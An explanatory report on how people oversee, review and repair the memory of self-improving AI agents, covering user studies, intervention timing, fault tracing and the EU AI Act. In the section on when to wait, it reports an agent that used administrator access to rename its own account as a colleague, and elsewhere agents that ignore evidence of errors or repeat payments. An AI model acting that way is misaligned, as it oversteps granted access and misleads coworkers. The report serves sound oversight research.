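Alignment measures whether an entry says what the user wanted stored, so 88% alignment doesn't mean that 88% of entries are correct. An accounts manager who mistakenly believes that last month's exchange rate is good enough would give the exchange-rate lesson a 5, and the memory would count as perfectly aligned. A true entry can also score badly if the user thinks it isn't worth keeping.

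The approval process may also have raised MemoSync's score, because participants had chosen most of the entries themselves and people tend to stand by their choices. The questionnaire also covered only entries in memory at the end of the session, so anything the agent had failed to save did not lower the score.

Monitoring accuracy has a similar limit, though it sounds closer to a catch rate. Participants rated how completely and accurately they believed the agent remembered each entry on the list. Since the list contained only what the agent had stored, the correct rating was always 5. Someone who rated everything 5 would have scored 100% on both measures without noticing any wrong lessons. Each questionnaire included an attention check to catch people who weren't reading, but it would not catch people who simply agreed with everything.

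This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' explanation for MemoSync's advantage. In an exploratory analysis, they found that participants' more accurate knowledge of the memory accounted for the better alignment. But the knowledge and alignment scores both come from ratings on the same form, so a person who tends to give high ratings will score high on both.

Another measure depends less on this habit. Participants estimated how far each entry had been applied in the finished program, and a language model rated the same thing by checking the program. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points on the five-point scale with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the shared file. People using MemoSync therefore had a better idea of how their agent had used its memory. That should help someone trace a bad payment back to the entry behind it, if they have already noticed that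 the payment is bad.

### A week of ordinary work

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Some mostly inspected the memory before deciding whether to step in, and others went straight to editing entries. One stopped the agent as soon as it cited an incorrect entry, a problem that had been difficult to notice in the long logs of earlier tools. Another left the agent running while writing a paper and later found that the audit had flagged an entry the agent had not followed. In the past, this developer said, "I would have just moved on and missed this deviation."

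The nine developers caught real errors, but nobody knows how many wrong entries they missed. Six let the agent work for longer stretches in the second half of their time with it, and some said they had become more willing to delegate. Several also wanted fewer confirmations, for example when they had stated a simple preference. Both reactions make sense if the memory is good, but complacency of the kind Bainbridge described in operators of reliable machines would also produce them. A week with nine people is too little to show which explanation is right.

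Zhang and colleagues also warn that when the agent chooses which entries to show, it influences what the developer thinks to check, and people tend to miss problems that an automatic aid does not flag. They recommend showing which entries the agent left out and why.

### Conflicts between entries

A person can see that two memory entries contradict each other without knowing which one is wrong. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Commit*, built an interface that looks for such conflicts when new information enters a memory. In one of their examples, an investment assistant learns that a student is excited about cryptocurrency. The system flags an older note that the student likes Warren Buffett's strategies, because Buffett has called cryptocurrencies "rat poison squared".

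Twelve people used this interface and ChatGPT's Canvas, an ordinary AI editing tool, to add three new facts to a list of 30 items. Each list was either a game design document or an assistant's memory of a user's finances. Participants had to change whatever conflicted with each new fact and leave the rest alone.

In 18 cases, Canvas found no conflicts. Participants accepted the result without further checks in 9 of them. In the other 9, they either spotted the problem themselves or tried again with a more specific request. One participant thought at first that there was no conflict, but five seconds later noticed one.

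That is the closest thing to a human catch rate for agent memory, but it is a poor substitute for one. Eighteen cases are consistent with anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of people accepting the result, and the uncertainty is wider still because the cases came from only ten people. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for conflicts. In an office, the new fact would arrive in the middle of other work, and fewer people would probably check it.

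Participants felt the new interface was better at identifying conflicts. Vaithilingam and colleagues had tuned it to flag too much rather than too little. In their benchmark, it found 1.6 times as large a share of the conflicts as a method that gave a language model the whole list at once, but a larger share of its flags were false alarms. Participants in an early trial said they preferred this trade-off because they could dismiss a false alarm with a quick look but considered a missed conflict catastrophic.

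In the same trial, coloured highlights sometimes drew people's attention entirely away from the unmarked items. So if the system misses a conflict, its highlights on other items may make a person less likely to find it.

Editing can also damage a memory. Canvas replaced or heavily rewrote the contents eight times, and participants had to restore an earlier version. This gives a company another reason to keep copies of its agent's memory.

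Conflict detection highlights a wrong lesson only if it contradicts something else in the memory. It would have missed the exchange-rate lesson in the example because the company's policy on rates was not in the memory.

### Rules about what the agent should forget

Developers can keep some information out of an agent's memory without anyone judging individual entries. Xu, Ding and colleagues collected 179 incidents in which 146 people had told an AI assistant something they later wanted it to forget, and sorted the incidents into 15 categories. These included familiar ones, such as health and money, and some that are rarely on official lists of sensitive data, such as negative opinions of oneself and tensions with colleagues or friends.

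FENCE lets users choose the categories they want protected. When a conversation falls into one of these, the assistant can use the information to answer but does not save it to memory. In a 15-person test, 12 participants found the assistant's memory easier to understand with FENCE than with ordinary controls that work only after something has been saved. They also rated it more usable and trustworthy. Mental effort was lower with FENCE, but the difference was not statistically significant.

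The information in these incidents was mostly private, not false, so the test provides little evidence about wrong lessons, but the method might work for them too. An accounts department could forbid its agent to save anything about exchange rates, tax rates or payment deadlines, which the agent should look up each time. That rule would have kept the exchange-rate lesson out of memory even if nobody had recognised it as wrong.

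The model that FENCE uses to apply its rules makes mistakes. On a set of 1,300 labelled messages, it found 82% of the category labels that the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it assigned were correct. It would therefore let some forbidden lessons through and block some useful ones. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, and one participant pointed out that a long chat can contain months of unrelated information worth keeping. Participants who trusted FENCE had no easy way to see what it had missed, though one sensibly proposed testing it by opening a new chat and asking about both a protected conversation and an ordinary one.

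### Proposals for memory that people can inspect and edit

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require. One is a memory that users can inspect, correct, add to and delete from. They suggest rules on how many clicks it takes to reach this memory, so that developers cannot hide it in a settings menu. They argue for regulation even where developers already offer such features, because a company may later remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

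Twelve of the 15 participants never reached the ordinary memory screen, which suggests that counting clicks would not be enough. A regulator could instead ask a sample of users to correct a memory and count how many succeed. Since seven participants tried to correct a memory through the chat, the agent could also open the relevant entry when a user asks it to forget something. Feng and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators check whether a required feature works as intended.

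*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) argues that people need to see, correct and delete what an agent remembers. It says deletion should still work after the agent has turned the information into a skill or absorbed it into its weights, so deletion is partly a problem of removing everything derived from an entry.

Ai sorts memories into facts, procedures and preferences, which helps a reviewer because each kind tends to go wrong in its own way. Facts go out of date or contradict each other, so a reviewer should look for a date and for duplicates. Procedures may look plausible but no longer work, and a reviewer will learn more by running one on a test copy of the software than by reading it. Preferences tend to be applied too broadly. If a user once turned down an overnight flight, the reviewer should check whether the agent now avoids such flights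 for everyone. Ai suggests, as a conjecture to test, saving a correction with the narrowest scope that explains it and widening the scope only after repeated, independent evidence.

None of these proposals shows that people would recognise a wrong lesson when they saw it. The proposals are still worth having, because people can't correct an entry that the product hides.

### The time a review takes

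The amount of reading is a problem even if reviewers are fairly good at it. The following example, whose inputs are all assumed, compares reviewing an entire memory bank with reviewing the entries the agent uses most.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the memory bank | 1,000 | Invented |
| Wrong entries | 50, spread evenly between often-used and rarely used ones | Invented |
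| Reading time per entry | 30 seconds | Invented |
| Catch rate | 39% | Borrowed from Dissanayake and colleagues' study of code review |
| Retrievals that return one of the 100 most-used entries | 60% | Invented |
| Entries the reviewer removes | Every wrong entry caught, and no sound ones | Simplification |

Before review, 5% of retrievals return a wrong entry. If a reviewer reads entries that account for a share u of retrievals and catches a share c of the wrong ones, the review removes a share c × u of the wrong retrievals.

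| | All 1,000 entries | The 100 most used |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Wrong entries caught | 19.5 | 2 |
| Wrong entries left | 30.5 | 48 |
| Wrong retrievals removed | 39% | 23% |
| Retrievals that still return a wrong entry | 3.1% | 3.8% |

In the short review, the reviewer finds only two wrong entries but still gets more than half of the benefit in a tenth of the time. A second person could read the same 100 entries. If two independent reviewers catch about 59% of the wrong entries, as the code-review figures suggest, they would remove 35% of the wrong retrievals in 100 minutes of work, nearly as much as one person would in a full day on the whole list.

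The 39% is probably too high for this job, because participants in the code-review study could run the program and spent far longer than 30 seconds on each task. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare an entry with one known fact. But Vaithilingam and colleagues estimated that a careful search for everything that conflicts with one new piece of information could easily take ten minutes, in lists of 30 to 65 items. At ten minutes per entry, the full review would take 167 hours and the short one almost 17. Comparing each of the 1,000 entries with every other would mean checking 499,500 pairs.

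Reviewers also delete sound entries by mistake. If they delete 5% of the sound entries they read, the full review removes about 48 useful lessons along with about 20 wrong ones. Whether this helps the agent depends on how much harm a wrong lesson does compared with the good a sound one does. Suspending a doubtful entry until somebody has tested it would be safer than deleting it.

The result also depends heavily on the wrong entries being evenly spread. Broad rules apply to many tasks, so wrong ones may be among the most used entries, which would favour the short review. But people may already have noticed and removed the wrong lessons that come up every day. If all 50 wrong entries were among the 900 less-used ones, the short review would find none of them.

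How often the agent uses an entry is also a poor guide to how much harm an error in it could do. The office agent might convert a supplier's invoice only a few times a year, but one mistake there can do more harm than many mistakes on small expense claims. A sensible review would therefore start with the most-used entries and add any that can affect a large payment, a legal duty or an action the company cannot reverse. Entries that the agent has never retrieved can wait, or the company can archive them unread.

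### The missing experiment

An experiment could replace the borrowed 39% with a measured figure. It would use a memory bank from a real agent and reviewers who know the work, such as accounts staff for an agent that pays invoices. Two experts would first check every entry, because a real memory bank contains some wrong lessons. The researchers would then cut the bank to 200 entries, including ten wrong ones they had planted. At 30 seconds per entry, a reviewer could read them all in 100 minutes.

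The planted entries could be modeled on those used in experiments on agents. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) inserted short memories while agents worked on websites. Some gave helpful advice, some gave plausible advice that was wrong for the task, and others came from a different task on the same website and served as controls. The paper tracked whether a memory changed what the agent did, whether the change persisted, and whether the agent recovered. A study of human reviewers should first test its planted entries this way and keep only those that mislead the agent. Otherwise it might count a reviewer as having failed for overlooking a harmless entry.

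The wrong lessons should include false facts, outdated rules, and rules that are right for one kind of task but too broad. At least one should be a misleading pattern spread over several entries. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked doubling a number with the word "Tuesday", and the agent answered 122 although it recognised that 61 was correct. Someone who reads entries one at a time may miss such a link.

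The study would split participants into three groups. The first would see only the list of entries. The second would also see where each entry came from, with a link to the original task. The third would see no list, and would see entries only when the agent was about to use them, as in MemoSync. The study would record how many planted errors people caught, how many sound entries they rejected, how long they took and how confident they were. Afterwards, the agent would do the same test tasks with each participant's version of the memory, the original, and a version with only the planted errors removed. Comparing the results would show whether a review improves the agent's work or just shortens the list.

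If p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates in two groups, the number of judgements of planted entries that each group needs is roughly

n ≈ 8 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To tell 39% from 54%, each group needs about 170 judgements, or 17 people with ten planted entries each. Some people are better reviewers than others, so one person's ten judgements are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, each group needs about 33 people. The MemoSync comparison had 44 in each group, and Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that future work should trace how mismatches in memory arise and how people detect and correct them.

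The results could change how a company uses its reviewers' time. If people caught few wrong lessons on the bare list but many when they saw an entry next to a task, the company could replace the periodic read-through with checking entries as the agent uses them. If they caught few in any group, human review could not be the main safeguard, and the company would have to rely more on testing lessons before they enter memory and on limiting the damage from wrong ones that get through.

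## Choosing when to intervene and undoing the damage

If reviewers miss wrong lessons the agent has learned, some will affect its live work, and a person then has to decide whether to stop it. Interrupting too early can waste time on an error the agent was about to correct, while waiting too long may mean the error has already taken effect, for example as a payment that has gone out. Stopping the agent also doesn't repair the harm it has already done or remove what it has since learned from its mistake.

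### Errors that agents correct themselves

*When to Intervene* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors without help. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs and 1,403 errors from agents working in web browsers and desktop programs.

The researchers marked up to three moments for each error. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the first step where the agent shows it has noticed, by saying so or trying to fix the problem. Recovery is the first step where the record shows that the error is gone, judged by a criterion written for that error. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to try again. Two language models labelled the runs separately, and three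 researchers then checked every label, though seeing the models' labels may have influenced their judgment.

Agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%.

| Model and tasks | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web only | 201 | 32.8% |

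GPT-5 did different tasks in a different agent program, so its low rate doesn't show that it is worse at recovering. Its records also had no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder for the annotators to confirm.

The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the web tasks, though one took 78. In 172 cases, the error went away without any sign that the agent had noticed it.

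An agent that recovers from one error may still fail the task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some, about the same as when they recovered from none (21%). Agents that had recovered from one error also recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier recovery helped, but the agents may simply have been better at fixing that type of error from the start.

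### When to wait

These recovery times suggest giving an agent a few steps before interrupting it, and a person watching it live will usually do so anyway. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that lets a user interrupt and redirect a running agent. In a test, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a recorded run, down from 145 seconds with an older tool. An agent that acts every 13 seconds would take about seven more actions in 90 seconds. By then it will have fixed most of the errors it can correct itself, but it may also have done something that is hard to undo, such as sending a payment.

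Whether to wait depends on what waiting could cost. If p is the chance that the agent corrects the error before it does harm, h the harm if it doesn't, and c the cost of interrupting, then a person should interrupt when

(1 − p) h > c

Suppose an interruption costs 5 euros of somebody's time. If p is 55%, roughly the average for the desktop and browser tasks, interrupting is worthwhile when the possible harm exceeds 11 euros. If p is 33%, the threshold is about 7 euros. The recovery rate therefore matters less than the size of the possible harm, which in an accounts office ranges from nothing to thousands of euros. These values of p are also on the high side, because Duan and colleagues counted any recovery before the end of the run, even if it came after the harm.

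Some actions need to be stopped before the agent takes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The useful time to intervene was before the renaming, because stopping the agent during the wait would have saved some computing time but left the account with the wrong name.

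Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents never fixed, and about three in ten of its requests for help were unnecessary. The researchers told the program where each error was, but a company's monitor would have to find it first. They also did not interrupt any agents, so their results don't show whether help would have fixed the errors that agents failed to fix themselves. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others.

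Another option is to wait until the agent stops and then check its work. AgentGUI can have a second language model do this, comparing the files with the task and telling the agent to continue if something is missing. In 50 runs for each of four small models, a single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and by 6 to 16 percentage points for the others. The task was to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records, and the scoring program checked only that the files existed. The experiment therefore showed that the audit helped with unfinished work, but didn't test whether it would notice a wrong figure.

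Waiting for an agent to correct a wrong lesson by itself is a poor choice, because it may not notice the error. An agent that types into the wrong box can see that nothing happens, but if it uses an old exchange rate, the form still accepts it. Even when there is clear evidence of an error, agents may not act on it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. Since the study included only failures, these figures don't contradict ReInBench's 52% recovery rate. A language model also labelled the runs, and no human checked the labels. Still, the runs suggest that someone has to tell the agent what is wrong. Cao and colleagues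 found that a capable agent can often repair its own program once it has been told.

A company should decide in advance when the agent will pause, based on the action it is about to take. The agent could work freely while it reads pages and fills in drafts, then stop before it pays, sends or deletes anything. It could also stop the first time it applies a lesson to a new kind of task. A person who sees it cite an unsuitable memory entry can stop it before the next planned pause.

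### What review costs

Every pause takes a reviewer's time, and it is hard to tell from an agent's accuracy how much review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, compared 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly on its own and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, however, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. At 50 requests a day, that is about 20 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 15 for Sonnet 5.

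The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Each agent states its confidence with its answer. The system accepts answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. If c is the share it accepts, a the accuracy of those answers and aₕ the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c a + (1 − c) aₕ

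The researchers choose the threshold that meets the target with the least review, then test it on new cases. The lower confidence limit, not just the average, must reach the target, so some of the review is needed only to allow for statistical uncertainty.

The method's weak point is aₕ. A company can measure it, but a test on old cases may have no reviewers, and under the method, the tester may then assume a value. Suppose an office agent's system accepts 70% of claims, of which 95% are right, and sends the other 30% to an accounts manager. Of the claims sent to the manager, 80% are already right. If the manager catches 39% of the errors, as reviewers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, and introduces no new ones, reliability rises from 90.5% to 92.8%. To reach 96%, the manager would have to catch about 92% of the errors. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting the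 lowest aₕ at which a system meets its target. A company could compare it with its reviewers' performance on planted errors.

Confidence is also a poor signal for finding wrong lessons, because an agent that believes a lesson will be confident when it applies it. The method allows other signals, such as the amount of a payment or the age of the memory entry behind it. The method can test rules for reviewing finished work on recorded runs, but rules for interrupting an agent need new runs, because an interruption changes what the agent does next. ReInBench's recorded runs therefore cannot show whether intervening helps.

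Companies already use a good deal of human review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Ten steps would be enough for most of the recoveries in ReInBench. But a step limit ignores what the agent is doing, so it wouldn't stop an agent from paying the wrong amount at step 3.

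The survey also reports that 74% rely on people to evaluate their agents. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and it covers testing during development as well as daily use, so the figure doesn't mean that people check every result in three quarters of companies. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed have a language model score each answer. They send the doubtful answers to experts and also check a random sample of the confident ones. Checking the random sample takes little extra work and could catch a wrong lesson the agent applies with confidence. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and practice may have changed since the survey closed in October 2025.

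### Tracing an error through memory

Once somebody finds a wrong result, the company has to find the lesson that caused it. This can be difficult because the agent may have written the lesson weeks earlier and merged or rewritten it since. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) automates part of the search.

The software records everything a memory system does as a graph with two kinds of nodes. Variables are pieces of text, such as a message, a memory entry or a prompt. Operations are the steps that read some variables and produce others, such as extracting a fact, updating an entry or searching the memory. Arrows connect each operation to its inputs and outputs. An ordinary log lists the same events chronologically, but doesn't show, for example, that an entry from March was used in an answer in May.

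The aim is to find the earliest decisive fault. An operation qualifies if it made a mistake, everything that fed into it was correct, and the final answer would have been right if this operation and all later ones had worked properly. A language model searches for it as follows:

1. It uses the question and the correct answer to find the original messages that probably contained the needed information.
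2. It takes the earliest item on its list and inspects the operations that used or produced it.
3. If they worked correctly, it adds their relevant outputs to the list and continues from there.
4. It stops when it finds the fault or runs out of steps.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 160 failures from four memory systems, for which people had identified the faulty operation. The table shows how often each method, using GPT-5.4, found that operation and how often it identified the right type of error.

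| Method | Faulty operation | Type of error | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log as one long text | 19% | 52% | 0.9 |
| Following the graph | 38% | 54% | 4.1 |
| Searching the recorded operations by keyword | 46% | 54% | 1.0 |

Keyword search did best overall, but following the graph did slightly better on Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and keeps updating them. Following the graph found 59% of the faulty operations on Mem0 but only 7.5% on another system. In a test on three systems, telling the model which messages contained the evidence and how the memory system worked raised its result from 44% to 58%.

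With these hit rates, a person should confirm the fault before deleting anything. Imperfect tracing can still be useful. Using it to decide which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite raised the system's score from 59.1% to 66.7%, while rewriting instructions without it lowered the score to 44.7%.

The method would be harder to use in an office. It needs the correct answer, which the company may not have until a supplier complains. It also assumes that each failure has a single decisive fault. The 160 failures involve remembering conversations, so they don't show whether the method can find a bad lesson about how to do a job.

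Finding everything a known wrong entry has affected is easier, because the software can follow the links forward from that entry without judging whether any operation was correct. This works only if the company has been recording the links all along, including which entries the agent retrieved for each task.

### Repairing one wrong entry

In another invented case, the office agent pays a supplier named Nordmann, which gives a 2% discount for payment within 10 days. The agent's memory says 30 days. Call this entry A. The memory writer has since used it to write two more:

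- Entry B says that Nordmann's sister company gives the same discount. It gives none.
- Entry C is a routine for Nordmann's invoices: attach the order number, pay on day 28 and deduct 2%.

The agent has used these entries in five tasks.

| Task | Entry used | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Nordmann's invoice for 5,000 euros on day 25 | A | 100 euros too little | Pay 100 euros |
| Pay Nordmann's invoice for 8,000 euros on day 28 | C | 160 euros too little | Pay 160 euros |
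| Pay the sister company's invoice for 10,000 euros on day 20 | B | 200 euros too little | Pay 200 euros |
| Pay Nordmann's invoice for 3,000 euros on day 8 | A | Correct | None |
| Send the finance department a cash forecast | B | Includes discounts that don't exist | Send a new forecast |

If the accounts manager deletes only A, the agent will still find C when the next Nordmann invoice arrives, and will again pay late and deduct 2%. The company will still owe the suppliers 460 euros. The agent may also learn A again, because the company's payment records now include two late payments with the discount. An agent that looks at old payments for guidance, as this one did with exchange rates, would take them as evidence. A full repair has five steps.

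The company stops the memory writer so that the agent can't store anything else based on A during the investigation, and saves a copy of the memory bank. It also blocks A from retrieval and holds any unsent payments to the two suppliers. The agent can continue unrelated work, using its memory without adding to it.

**Trace.** Someone follows the recorded sources forward from A to B and C, then lists every task that retrieved any of the three. All five tasks need checking, including the one that turned out correct.

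**Remove.** The company deletes A and B, along with any copies in summaries or the search index. C also contains good advice from a different task, to attach the order number, so the memory writer can rebuild C from that task alone. The company should also change the verdicts on the four bad tasks from success to failure, or the memory writer may later use those tasks as good examples.

**Replay.** The agent repeats the five tasks on a test copy, with payments and email switched off. This shows whether the repaired memory leads to the right results and how much each supplier should have received. Deng and colleagues warn that replaying everything downstream of an error can be prohibitively expensive, and that later steps can still fail after someone fixes the first one. The company should therefore replay only the affected tasks and have a person check the amounts.

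**Correct outside effects.** The company pays the missing 460 euros and sends finance a new forecast. Someone should also ask whether finance has already acted on the old one, since a new forecast won't reverse a decision to spend the money. This step comes last because the replay establishes the right amounts, but an urgent case, such as a supplier about to stop deliveries, should not wait for the replay.

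Before turning the memory writer back on, the company should mark the two late payments in its records as errors and put the real discount terms in the agent's instructions. The problem arose because the agent lacked this information, so it could happen again without these changes. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

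Restoring last month's copy of the memory bank would remove all three entries at once, but it would also remove everything useful the agent had learned since. At 100 a day, three working weeks would add 1,500 lessons. Restoring the copy is reasonable if the company has no record of which entries came from A, or if there are too many wrong lessons to remove one at a time.

Neither method reverses a payment, and a careless repair can send a second one. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents restored from a saved state paid twice because the saved state did not record that the payment had gone out. In UndoBench, a test of recovery, agents that retried after losing a confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials. A common safeguard is to attach a unique key to each request so the receiving service can recognise a repeat. In another benchmark, LIMBO, this reduced duplicates from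 28% to 4%. For the office agent, a person should approve each corrective payment after checking the bank's record rather than the agent's.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of these abilities for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not qualify.

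Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
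- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stop button isn't enough for a learning agent, because it ends the current task but leaves the wrong lesson in memory for the next one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention memory. One could argue that nobody can effectively oversee such an agent without being able to read and correct what it has learned, but the text leaves that to interpretation. It also doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

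Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market or into service, its developers must also eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

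That describes the learning loop of a self-improving agent quite well. But the rule does not specify whether a system with fixed weights and a growing text memory "continues to learn", even though its behaviour changes while in use. It is also unclear how far the rule covers ordinary mistakes. An agent that learns to reject applicants from a certain school clearly produces biased outputs, but one that learns the wrong payment deadline may not.

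These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products EU safety law already regulates.
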